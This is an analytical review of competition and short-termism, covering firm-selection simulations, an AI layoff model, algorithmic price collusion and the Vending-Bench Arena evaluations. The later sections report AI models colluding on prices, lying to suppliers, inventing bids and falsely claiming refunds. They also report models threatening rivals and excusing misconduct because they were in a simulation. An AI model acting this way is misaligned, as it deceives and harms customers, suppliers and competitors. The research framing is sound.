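A single judgement in period 15 resembles a venture capitalist's early decision whether to keep funding a company. Compared with continuous selection, it raised the error rate by 7% to 15% under strong selection and by 17% to 33% under weak selection, with the largest increase for sequential firms. Using the previous 20 periods of results as well as the current one made selection slightly more accurate for blind firms, whose results fluctuate, but less accurate for the other three kinds.

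When Levinthal and Posen put equal numbers of integrated and blind firms into the same strongly selective market, 63% of the survivors were integrated firms. An integrated firm was also the best performer nearly 80% of the time, but sequential firms lost to blind ones.

The simulation supports a narrower claim than the usual one about patience, because all four kinds of firm have the same average prospects. It shows that slow or erratic firms can lose to steadier ones that are no better in the long run. In the worked example, by contrast, the slower firm eventually earns more than the other. Levinthal and Posen reason that such a firm could also lose, but they did not simulate that case.

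### When facing competition makes a firm stronger

Research on how firms develop over decades presents competition more favourably. When a firm falls short of its target, it looks for improvements. If it finds some, its rivals' results suffer, so they look for improvements too, which puts the first firm under pressure again. Organisational researchers call this Red Queen competition, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must keep running to stay in place.

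The hard disk drive industry offers a detailed test. Between 1956 and 1998, 171 companies made disk drives, and there were 157 exits from the business. One way to measure a company's experience of competition is to add up the domestic rivals with similar drives that it faced in each past year. A company that faced four such rivals in each of two years has eight rival-years of experience.

A company's exit rate was about 1.2% lower for each rival-year (one close rival faced for one year) it had accumulated while small. After ten years with five close rivals, a small company's exit rate was therefore about 45% lower than that of an otherwise similar company that had faced none. Companies with no close rivals became more likely to leave the industry over time.

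Experienced companies were also harder to compete against. If a company's small domestic rivals had a combined 50 rival-years of experience, its exit rate was about 22% higher, though this estimate is less certain. At the highest level of experience in the data, the exit rate more than tripled.

Competition did not appear to strengthen large companies in this way, possibly because their size protected them from the pressure to improve. They were ahead in technology, though. In 1985, 79% of large manufacturers made medium- or high-capacity drives, compared with 46% of small ones.

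These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that the weaker firms generally survive competition. But they do not come from a natural experiment, since companies chose which drives to make. They also do not distinguish companies that improved under pressure from companies that were already strong and outlasted the weak. Nor do they show whether some of the companies that closed early would have become better than the survivors, which would be the error Levinthal and Posen studied.

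### When old lessons mislead

The benefit of having faced competition can be limited to a particular period or market. Among retail banks in Illinois, recent experience of competition lowered the risk of failure, but experience from much earlier in a bank's life could raise it, possibly because the bank had become good at beating rivals that no longer existed. Disk drive makers from countries with fierce domestic competition were not noticeably stronger competitors abroad, once the estimates accounted for the general growth of global competition.

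Another of March's simulations suggests how a successful organisation can lose touch with its market. It models an organisation of 50 people who hold beliefs about 30 facts. The organisation updates its official view from the beliefs of the best-informed people, and everyone else learns from the official view. In each period, every fact has a 2% chance of changing.

If nobody ever leaves, the official view becomes more accurate at first. But once everyone agrees, no one holds a different belief that could correct it, and its accuracy eventually falls to the level of guesswork. If each person instead has a 10% chance per period of being replaced by a newcomer, the official view stays moderately accurate. The newcomers know less on average than the people they replace, but a few are right about something the organisation has got wrong.

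### Cash and the timing of exit

The firms in Levinthal and Posen's simulation have no cash reserves. Their survival in each period depends only on how far they are behind the best firm, whereas a real firm can usually carry on until its money runs out. Suppose the steady and searching firms each cost 50 a round to run. The searching firm then loses 6, 10 and 5 in rounds 2 to 4 and makes a profit from round 5. If it has 21 in reserve or can borrow that much, it survives however far ahead its rival is.

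Levinthal and Posen argue that backers, too, must judge the future from past and current results. That seems too pessimistic as a general rule, because investors can also examine a prototype or a research plan. Flammer and Bansal found that share prices rose on the day shareholders narrowly approved long-term pay. But Tiger's clients left before technology shares fell, so a firm that relies on outside money can still lose it before its decisions pay off.

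The simulation also leaves out new firms and changes in the market. New firms could replace some of the good ones that selection removes by mistake. A changing market could make early results an even worse guide, or leave a patient firm with a product that nobody wants by the time it is ready.

A test on real companies would need firms with similar early results, some of which got more time for reasons unrelated to their prospects. Venture capital might provide such cases. Many funds must return their investors' money by a fixed date, so a start-up backed by an old fund may lose its support sooner than a similar one backed by a new fund. If the start-ups with more time often overtook their competitors, that would be evidence that investors normally give up too early. If most of them still failed, just later, the early results were a good enough guide. The simulation predicts that extra time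 matters most for companies that finish their product before working out how to sell it.

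## Replacing staff with AI when rivals do the same

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models firms that know exactly what will happen if they and their rivals replace workers with AI, unlike the firms in Levinthal and Posen's simulation, which could not see where their choices would lead. The firms in this model still replace more workers than is good for their own owners, because workers are also customers. A firm that lays someone off keeps all the savings, but most of the lost spending would have gone to other firms.

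### How far each firm goes

In the paper's main example, a worker's wage is 1 and AI can do the same job for 0.3, so a firm saves s = 0.7 by replacing the worker. New jobs or benefits make up 30% of the lost wage, so the worker's income falls by 0.7. Workers spend half their income on their own sector's products, so each replaced job costs the sector l = 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 in sales. Firms share the sector's sales equally, so with ten firms, the one that replaces the worker loses 0.035 and the other nine lose 0.315 between them.

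Firms start with the jobs that are easiest to automate. Once a firm has automated a share α of its jobs, fitting AI to the next one costs an extra k × α, where k is 1 in this example. The firm stops when the next job would bring no gain:

s − l/N − kα = 0, so α = (s − l/N) / k.

If all N firms decided together, they would count the whole loss of sales and choose

α = (s − l) / k.

Compared with no automation, a firm's profit per original job changes by

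(s × its own α) − (l × the average α of all firms) − (k/2 × its own α²).

| Number of firms | Share of jobs automated | Gain in profit per original job | Fall in workers' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, or all firms acting together | 35% | 0.061 | 24.5% |
| 2 | 52.5% | 0.046 | 36.8% |
| 10 | 66.5% | 0.012 | 46.6% |
| Very many | 70% | 0 | 49% |

As competition increases, firms lay off more workers and profit less from doing so. The 35% rate in the first row is best only for owners, since workers would be better off with no automation.

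Suppose one of the ten firms stops automating at 35% while the others continue to 66.5%. Its profit falls by 0.038 per job compared with no automation, because its rivals' layoffs reduce its sales and it saves less on wages than they do. Each rival gains 0.023, about twice what it would have gained if the tenth firm had joined in. The model does not cover what happens to the tenth firm afterwards. If each firm made 0.5 per job before AI arrived, the tenth firm would still make 0.462 and could stay in business. It would be in danger only if its margins were already thin, like those of a firm near break-even in Dewatripont and Tirole's theory.

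The model has only one period, so the firms cannot be short-sighted, and more patient owners would make the same choices. Each firm's choice is also the best one for it whatever its rivals do, so a better forecast of their behaviour would not change it either.

Firms in this example still gain slightly from AI, but they can end up worse off than before it existed if AI is only a little cheaper than workers. If AI cost 0.8 per job instead of 0.3, the saving of 0.2 would be less than the 0.35 of lost sales, so the firms as a group would do best if none of them automated. But if every job were equally easy to automate, each firm would still replace its whole staff and lose 0.15 per job, which is a prisoner's dilemma.

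In the model, the problem gets worse when AI produces more than the worker it replaces. Each firm then hopes to take sales from its rivals by automating faster, but when they all do, none gains market share.

### Taxes, basic income and agreements

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on each automated job would fully correct the firms' incentives. The table applies their formulas to ten firms with the same numbers.

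| Measure | Share the firms automate | Best share for the firms together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 35% |
| Universal basic income, or a tax on profits | 66.5% | 35% |
| Giving workers all of the profits | 63.6% | 35% |
| Retraining that raises replaced income from 30% to 60% | 68% | 50% |
| An agreement among five of the ten | 52.5% for members, 66.5% for the rest | 35% |
| A tax of 0.315 per automated job | 35% | 35% |

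A basic income adds the same amount to demand however many people a firm lays off, so it does not change the firm's layoff decision. A profit tax takes the same fraction of profit whatever the firm does, so the most profitable choice stays the same. Retraining reduces the harm from each layoff, but firms respond by automating slightly more. If laid-off workers regularly moved into better-paid jobs, layoffs would increase demand and firms would automate too little.

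The tax makes each firm pay for the 0.315 of sales that its rivals lose. The firms recover their 0.061 per job only if the government returns the revenue to them. If it gives the money to workers instead, firms earn about 0.006, less than the 0.012 they earn with no tax, even after counting what the workers spend in the sector. Firms might therefore support an automation tax in principle but oppose any version that compensates the people they laid off.

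According to the paper, voluntary agreements are unlikely to work because firms outside them benefit from the members' restraint. An agreement among five of the ten firms would still raise its members' gain from 0.012 to 0.021 per job, but outsiders would gain 0.036, so each member would be tempted to leave.

Repeated dealings might hold an agreement to limit automation together, as they can with an agreement to avoid a price war. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt it, because firms cannot observe how much their rivals have automated and because automation is hard to reverse. But their profit formula suggests that cooperation is easier than they think. Suppose the firms chose again every year and responded to any breach by automating freely from then on. Restraint would then pay at any discount factor of at least 0.5, however many firms there were, whereas ten firms trying to avoid a price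 war need 0.9. A firm that breaks the agreement in this model has less to gain, because it saves on wages but does not capture its rivals' customers. The threat of automating in response can deter a breach even if automation is hard to reverse, but only if rivals can detect the breach.

### Where the lost spending goes

The result depends on layoffs reducing spending within the sector, so it changes with how broadly the sector is defined. Few people spend half their wages on the products of the industry they work in. If workers spent only 2% of their income there, ten firms would automate just 1.3 percentage points more than was best for them. The larger numbers make sense for consumer businesses as a whole, because layoffs in one industry reduce spending in all the others, but there are far too many of these businesses to reach an agreement.

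In the main model, owners spend none of their profits in the sector. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also consider owners who do. If owners spent half of their profits there, as workers do with their wages, ten firms would still automate 63.6% of jobs when 35% would be best. This remaining gap comes entirely from the cost of fitting AI into the business, which the model treats as money that nobody receives. If that money went to engineers and consultants who also spend half their income in the sector, each replaced job would take 0.7 from a worker and give 0.7 to other people who spend the same share of it there. Total demand would not change, and the firms would choose to automate 70% of jobs, which would also be the best level for them.

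Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that wealthy owners mostly save extra income or spend it on luxuries, and that a mass-market firm cannot quickly switch to selling luxuries. This is plausible, but extra saving also tends to lower interest rates, which encourages other people to borrow and spend. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that in an economy without frictions this would replace the lost demand and remove the case for the tax. They think the problem remains when interest rates are already near zero or when laid-off workers cannot borrow, but they have not yet modelled this formally.

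In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite a scenario from the research firm Citrini in which AI layoffs cause a downward spiral with "no natural brake". *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* objects to this scenario on the grounds that prices are the brake, because people buy more when things get cheaper. Prices do fall in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, but the basic version fixes each firm's output, so lower prices can't lead to more sales. Lower prices do help customers whose income comes from outside the sector, but their calculation of the total loss leaves out this benefit because it counts only profits and wages.

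In *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, Bayraktar (2026) models a whole economy in which wages and the return on capital adjust and households save. In the model, automation lowers long-run consumption when it hits low-skilled workers hard, makes it harder for them to gain skills, makes existing equipment obsolete and benefits a small group of owners. It raises consumption when productivity gains are larger, less equipment becomes obsolete and ownership is wider. Bayraktar's rough comparison with American data places the United States near the boundary between the two cases. But some of the most important inputs are assumptions, including how automation affects people's chances of moving into skilled work.

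### When keeping staff pays if others do too

In *The Reverse Big Push*, the most direct reply to the paper, Banerjee and Wang (2026) agree that layoffs shrink other firms' markets but dispute that automating is always the best choice. They consider local service firms such as law offices and design studios. A firm with a full team of specialists can charge more and pays less of each dollar of sales to an AI supplier, but it owes salaries even when business is slow. An automated firm has a small payroll and pays for AI only as orders come in. A team is therefore worth having only in a busy market.

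Suppose a firm with a team keeps 90% of its sales after AI fees and pays 40 in salaries, while an automated firm keeps 50% and pays 10. Each firm sells 60 to clients from elsewhere, and local workers spend half their wages on local services. Each firm's sales are 80 if all the firms keep their teams, but fall to 65 if they all automate.

| What the other firms do | Profit with a full team | Profit after automating |
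|---|---|---|
| Keep their teams | 32 | 30 |
| Automate | 18.5 | 22.5 |

Every firm prefers to do what the others do, and all of them earn more if they all keep their teams. In this example, a firm earns more by automating than by keeping its team only after more than a third of firms have automated. Even then, a firm that keeps its team still makes a profit. Firms also need to believe that the others will keep their teams, because expecting the market to shrink can be enough to start layoffs.

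The remedy also differs between the two models. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, a tax is needed for as long as displaced workers go without equivalent income. In Banerjee and Wang's model, automated firms pay those that keep their teams, and the payments can end once the teams are back, because no firm then wants to automate alone. Banerjee and Wang also find that local ownership of firms can make the trap more likely, whereas in *The AI Layoff Trap* recycling profits makes over-automation less severe.

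Which model fits depends on whether clients will still pay enough extra for skilled staff, which probably differs between a law office and a call centre and could change as AI improves. Neither paper tests its model on data from real firms.

### Cutting the people who would become experts

Layoffs can also hurt the firm that makes them. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, argues that managers see AI produce plausible work and conclude they no longer need the people who used to do it. Hiring slows, and fewer beginners learn the trade. The firm seems to do well until something unusual breaks and nobody understands the system well enough to repair it. Rohde compares this to debt, since the firm maintains its output today by using up skills it will need later.

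Rohde offers no new data. The best evidence he cites is a 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It found that experienced programmers working on their own large projects took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had sped them up. This shows that people can misjudge how much AI is helping them. The trial is poor evidence about what AI can replace now, because the tools have improved a great deal since.

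Whether it is short-sighted to stop training beginners depends on how much they would be worth years later. Suppose a trainee costs a firm 20 a year more than using AI for five years, and is then worth 20 a year more than the alternatives for ten years. At a discount rate of 8%, the training costs about 80 in present value and brings in about 91, so a firm that doesn't train loses value. At 15%, close to the average hurdle rate that Gormsen and Huber found, the training costs about 67 and brings in about 50, so the firm turns it down.

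But trainees can leave. If more than about one in eight left as soon as their training ended, even the firm that discounts at 8% would lose money. A far-sighted firm may therefore prefer to let its rivals do the training and hire their experienced staff later. If every firm thinks this way, the industry runs short of experts even though no firm was short-sighted. Firms face the same problem with experiments. Levinthal and March noted that each firm would rather leave experimenting to others.

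A firm also has to guess what AI will be able to do in five years. If AI can do the expert's job by then, a firm that cut its trainees will have made the right choice, at least for its own profits.

### What the layoffs show so far

Companies attribute job cuts to AI. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. The software company Salesforce replaced 4,000 customer-support workers with AI agents, according to Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas. They also report that technology companies laid off more than 100,000 people in 2025 and cited AI as a main reason in over half the cases.

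These statements give companies' stated reasons for layoffs, which may not be their actual reasons. An opinion article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) suggested that technology companies might be reversing earlier overhiring and giving investors the explanation they most wanted to hear. It noted that US unemployment was 4.3% in March 2026, average hourly pay was stable and demand for software engineers was booming. A low national unemployment rate can hide losses in particular jobs, but it is hard to reconcile with the collapse in spending that the trap would require.

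FCLTGlobal, an organisation that promotes long-term investment, writes that Wall Street has welcomed the savings from AI-related layoffs. It warns that some cuts may have more to do with executives' own bonuses and pleasing investors than with AI. If so, the pressure comes from the share price, as in Stein's model, rather than from rivals. But FCLTGlobal gives no figures on how share prices reacted, and investors might welcome a cut because the company had too many staff.

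The evidence on young workers is more systematic. Stanford researchers found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen 16% relative to other workers since late 2022, according to Fortune (2026). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, replied that the same researchers had found growth in entry-level jobs where AI assists people instead of replacing them. *Young Workers Haven't Been Replaced by AI* disputes the finding altogether and argues that economists are looking for young workers in the wrong places.

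*Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* cites a Harvard study that followed individual firms. In the study, the number of junior staff at firms that adopted AI fell by 7.7% over six quarters from early 2023, while senior employment kept growing. One would expect this pattern if firms were cutting the jobs in which people learn. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that do may differ in other ways. The fall also began only months after ChatGPT's release, which is early for AI to have replaced many people.

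The wider research is divided. *AI & Jobs*, a review by the advocacy group TechEquity, covered 28 of the publications that news and opinion articles cite most often. Thirteen of them reported or predicted significant job losses from AI. That total combines measured losses with forecasts, which are much weaker evidence.

Even a firm that did lay off staff because of AI may not be in a trap, because it would automate some jobs whenever AI was cheaper, whether or not its rivals suffered. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for industries where profits fall as layoffs spread, since a cheaper way of working would normally raise profits. They expect the worst damage in industries with many small competitors, not among dominant technology companies like those in the headlines. They also accept that job losses are still too small for the effect to show.

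Low profits alone would not confirm the theory. FCLTGlobal cites a New York Times report that many companies were still waiting for their AI spending to make a material difference to profits, but this could mean that the technology had not yet saved them much. To test whether firms that keep their staff lose out, researchers would need to compare their profits with those of similar competitors that made cuts. They would also need to track the firms long enough to see whether those that made cuts had to rehire experienced people at a higher price.

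## AI systems that set prices and run competing shops

In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, AI does a worker's job more cheaply, but the firm still decides how much to automate. Some firms also let software make business decisions, especially about prices. When software makes the decisions, the argument about competition is easier to test, because researchers can run the same market many times and change a single instruction.

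A seller's restraint helps customers when the seller declines to join its rivals in a cartel (an agreement to keep prices up), but not when it declines to undercut them.

### How an algorithm learns to punish price cuts

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated markets in which sellers used Q-learning, an older kind of machine learning that works by trial and error. For each price it could charge, a Q-learning algorithm keeps an estimate of the total profit that would follow, given the prices sellers charged recently. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another at random. After each period, it moves the estimate for the price it chose closer to

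profit this period + δ × best estimate for the situation it now faces,

where δ is the discount factor.

The algorithms consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, although they had no way to communicate. If one cut its price, a limited period of low prices followed before prices gradually rose again. The algorithms learned this punishment without being programmed to use it, because each one's estimates came to include its rival's likely response.

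The demand formula from their market shows why the punishment works. The table applies it to two sellers, each with a cost of 1 per unit, and 100 potential customers. Customers' tastes differ, so the cheaper seller does not attract all of them.

| Prices | Profit of A | Profit of B |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.92, the best price for the two together | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| A cuts to 1.66 while B stays at 1.92 | 41.2 | 20.1 |
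| Both charge 1.47, the competitive price | 22.3 | 22.3 |

Suppose a price cut leads to one period of competitive prices, after which both sellers return to 1.92. With a discount factor of 0.95, A's profit over the two periods is worth 33.7 + 0.95 × 33.7 = 65.7 if it keeps its price, but only 41.2 + 0.95 × 22.3 = 62.4 if it cuts. With a discount factor of 0.5, cutting is worth more, 52.4 against 50.6. The two choices are worth the same at a discount factor of about 0.65. An algorithm with a discount factor of zero would ignore the punishment. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Calvano and his co-authors found collusion weakened when all the algorithms had a lower discount factor.

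A seller that never responds to a price cut does badly. In the second row, B earns 20.1, less than it would at competitive prices. Refraining from price cuts is profitable only if the other seller expects retaliation.

Later research found that the result depends on details such as how much the algorithms experiment and whether rivals use the same algorithm. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested seven learning methods in a harsher market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most pairs of methods ended up near the competitive price, although some took millions of periods. The main exception was UCB, a simple method that kept prices near the maximum when both sellers used it.

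### German petrol stations

Pricing software has been widely available to German petrol stations since 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied how it affected the stations' margins. Stations did not announce when they adopted the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from abrupt changes in a station's behaviour, such as how many times a day it changed its price and how quickly it reacted to rivals.

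Margins rose only where all the local competitors had adopted the software. In an early draft from 2020, the researchers reported that in places with two stations, margins rose 28% if both adopted it and did not change if only one did. Stations without a local competitor did not increase their margins after adopting, so the increase elsewhere probably did not come just from better predictions of what drivers would pay.

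The researchers could have mistaken some other change, such as a new manager, for adoption. Stations that adopted may also have differed from those that did not, although the researchers tried to allow for this by using decisions made at the headquarters of each petrol brand. Even so, this is the best evidence here from a real market, and it suggests that competing firms became less aggressive after handing over their pricing, and that drivers paid more as a result.

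### Language models as price-setters

Q-learning needs a long and expensive training period before it sets prices well, which limits its practical use, whereas a language model can start at once. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put two copies of GPT-4 in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used and told each, in everyday language, to maximise its firm's long-run profit. The models could see recent prices and write notes to themselves, but could not send each other messages. The instructions did not mention collusion or that the competitor was a computer.

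The researchers tested two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of 300 periods for each. One version repeated the importance of profit, while the other mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to considerably higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. A firm could therefore cause high prices through its wording of an innocent-looking instruction. The researchers later obtained similar results with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

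The models' notes suggest they priced this way to avoid price wars. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To check whether such notes affected prices, Fish and her co-authors returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced a model's plans with a warning about price wars. The model then charged substantially more. This is stronger evidence than an executive's explanation of a decision, because the experiment changed the stated reason and measured the effect on prices.

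The same paper cites Han, Huffman and Liu (2024), who found that human managers with weaker cognitive skills overestimated what they would gain by undercutting rivals, started more price wars and earned less. Some of the price-cutting that people blame on competition may therefore be a mistake. More capable software might make fewer such mistakes, and customers would then lose the lower prices that result from them.

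Keppo and colleagues tested the effect of patience directly. They told some copies of the open model DeepSeek-R1 to maximise profit over a long period and others to consider only the short term.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two short-sighted models | About 0% |
| Two patient models, one with less market data | 7% |
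| One patient model, one Q-learning algorithm | 2% to 8% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

The results mostly fit the 1 − 1/N condition, under which cooperation needs more patience as the number of firms grows. The exception is that three sellers raised prices further above the competitive level than two did, though they took longer. The experiment also suggests that a firm can set how patient its pricing software is through the instructions it writes. A board that wants a patient human executive has to rely on less direct methods, such as later vesting dates.

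Prices also depend on how a firm connects the model to its market. In Bichler and colleagues' experiments, models that received the full record of rivals' prices and set a new price every period kept prices high, even where the cheapest seller took every customer. When models received summaries of their own profits and set a pricing plan only every 25 periods, their prices drifted towards the competitive level. A regulator who read only the model's instructions could miss this difference.

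In a mixed market, one model sometimes held its price near the maximum while the other settled slightly lower and took most of the sales. The first then briefly cut its price to win some customers before raising it again. Both could keep their prices above cost this way without following a fixed agreement.

These experiments count against the idea that competition always forces price-setters into short-term decisions. The patient models avoided undercutting each other, and customers paid higher prices as a result. However, the markets were very simple, with few sellers, no new entrants and no authority that might investigate.

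### Rival vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in business, runs Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and operates a vending machine for a simulated year. The model finds suppliers, negotiates, sets prices and answers customers. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* lists dishonest suppliers and delivery problems among the difficulties, and gives the main score as an average over five runs.

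In a separate version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing vending machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade goods and send money. TechFeed reports that in the July 2026 round the models knew their competitors were AI systems, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine.

Both versions score only the final bank balance and instruct the model to do whatever it takes to maximise it, so the model has no reason to protect its reputation for the following year. The fixed end date also weakens cooperation, because no one can punish a seller for breaking an agreement on the last day. If every seller knows that, they have little reason to keep the agreement the day before either.

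The models tried to form cartels. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded all three rivals to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, according to Claude World. It also falsely told a supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, and got a 40% discount. In the July round, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost each seller $1.50. When its rivals agreed, it immediately charged $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026).

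That one-cent cut is close to the textbook case of a firm slightly undercutting its rivals. Suppose customers buy 90 drinks a day and always choose the cheapest. If three sellers all charge $2.15, each sells 30 and makes a profit of $19.50. If one drops its price to $2.14, it sells all 90 and makes $57.60, nearly three times as much, while the others earn nothing. The advantage lasts only until they respond.

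Models also used threats to hold agreements together. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Claude Opus 4.8 warning a competitor that it and an ally had deeper reserves and would outlast the competitor in a price war. The post also describes the model joining an agreement and raising the prices of its main drinks by about 34%.

In the GPT-4 pricing experiments, the models set high prices without any discussion. Here the models made explicit agreements, which are much easier to prosecute when people make them. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) warns that courts may find it impossible to attribute intent, in the usual sense, to an AI system. Some of the models, however, wrote that they were colluding.

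### Did the better-behaved models earn less?

The table covers the Arena rounds after February. Andon has changed the competitors from round to round, so it is safer to compare models within a round than across rounds.

| Round in 2026 | Order of finish | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | GPT-5.5 ahead of Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 paid refunds and quoted real prices to suppliers, but joined cartels. Opus 4.7 paid no refunds and invented quotes. |
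| May | GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 ahead of Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than earlier Claude models, and Andon found no deception by it. |
| June | GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 ahead of Claude Fable 5 | Fable 5 started every cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations and GPT-5.5 never did. |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol about $7,400, Opus 5 about $7,000, Kimi K3 about $3,200 | Sol undercut its own price floor. Opus 5 broke truces. |

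The rounds do not show a consistent penalty for honesty. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the spring while granting all of the hundreds of refund requests it received. Three hundred refunds of $2.50 each would have cost it $750. That is a noticeable amount, since the two leading models in July finished with about $7,000 each, but a better-run business could earn that back elsewhere.

GPT-5.5's refusal to join cartels in June is harder to interpret as a sacrifice, because the lawful choice may also have been the most profitable one. Customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option, so a seller outside a cartel can undercut its members and take their sales. Similarly, in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's example, firms outside an agreement to limit automation gained more than its members.

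Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 and earned less, but Andon attributes the poor results to bad management, so the comparison is weak evidence that good behaviour reduces earnings. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, and in one run it spent more than $9,000 on a "membership". It accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated and often left its machine mostly empty. It also kept its Coke priced well above competitors' after sales had stopped. A refusal to deceive may explain some of the weaker bargaining, since Opus 4.7 used invented quotes, but it does not explain the other mistakes.

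When Opus 4.8 turned down an unethical option, it usually cited the risk of punishment, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had more often given ethical reasons. A manager that behaves well only because it expects penalties might behave worse in a market where penalties are rare.

Claude Fable 5 broke rules more often and did not profit from it, finishing last of the three models. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it lied to a supplier about a cheaper offer and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock. It called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", then considered presenting such an agreement as "market stabilization".

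In other Andon simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten. The Arena comparison uses only five runs. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which gave it more opportunities to propose a deal, but a larger share of its emails also concerned coordination.

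Anthropic had said that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that the model nevertheless invented supplier bids, broke truces and ignored refund requests. It finished about $400 behind GPT-5.6 Sol in the Arena, the version of the test with competitors. Its much higher score of $11,181.87 came from the solo version, though some press coverage presented that figure as a competitive result.

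The solo version also casts some doubt on the claim that competition is to blame. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that Opus 4.6 averaged $8,017.59 there, partly by telling a customer it had processed a refund when it had not. No rival was threatening to put it out of business. Telling a model to maximise money, with weak penalties for lying, seems to be enough to produce such behaviour.

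Models can report each other for unfair conduct in the Arena, but Opus 4.8 concluded that the rules did not forbid price coordination. Some models also recognised that they were in a simulation and used this as an excuse. Fable 5, for example, reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were not real. It might behave better with real customers, or it might find another excuse.

Much of the misconduct was non-cooperative rather than short-sighted. In the simulation, withholding a refund raises the final balance unless customers leave in response, and the score excludes everything after the year ends. A real shop would still have to deal with the customer. To measure the financial cost of restraint, researchers would need to run the same model against the same competitors many times, with and without a rule that it must pay refunds and tell suppliers the truth. Comparing different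 models doesn't separate the effect of honesty from the effect of skill.

### Shops with real customers

Andon also lets AI systems run real shops. By August 2025 it had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with total sales of more than $14,000, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). AI agents decided what to stock, what to charge and which suppliers to use, and could pay Andon to restock the machines. Anthropic had tested an earlier version in its own office that year and concluded it would not yet hire its model to run such a business.

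Later agents named Luna and Mona managed physical shops. According to Distill Intelligence's summary, Mona made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales and accepted a loss on one event to gain exposure. Giving up money now for more customers later is the opposite of short-termism, if the exposure was worth the loss.

These shops test whether AI can run a business, but they provide little evidence about competition. Their agents did not compete with similar AI-run shops for the same customers, and many of the vending machines' customers worked in AI and may have enjoyed the experiment for its own sake. Andon can also keep a shop open for research when it loses money, so the results don't show which kind of manager the market would remove.

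### Models trained on what customers choose

The vending models were already trained, so competition could affect only how they behaved. Companies may also retrain models on whatever sells. El and Zou (2025) tested the effects of such retraining in *Moloch's Bargain*. They had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write pairs of sales pitches for electronic products listed on Amazon. Twenty customers simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose the pitch they preferred. El and Zou then trained each model on the winning pitches, and in a second method also trained it to predict the customers' comments.

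They then compared the trained models with the originals on 1,024 new products. A separate AI system checked whether the pitches misrepresented the product.

| Model and training method | Comparisons won against the original model | Misleading pitches before training | Misleading pitches after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, winning pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
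| Qwen, winning pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, winning pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

The trained model once described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. El and Zou also tested the second Llama model on people, who preferred its pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The improvement in sales was therefore not due only to how the simulated customers behaved.

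When Llama was trained only on winning pitches, its sales rose by 6.3 percentage points and its deceptive marketing by 5.7%. When it was trained on comments as well, sales rose by 5.9 points and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. The paper's headline result, a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, combines the sales figure from the first model with the deception figure from the second. Qwen became more deceptive, but its sales barely rose.

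The increases in deception are also small in absolute terms. If each model wrote one pitch per product, the 14.0% rise means about 27 misleading pitches instead of 23. Chance could easily explain that difference. The result for social media is stronger. After training with comments, Qwen's posts won 57.5% of the comparisons, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. But under the same method, that share fell from 7.78% to 5.53% in Llama's posts.

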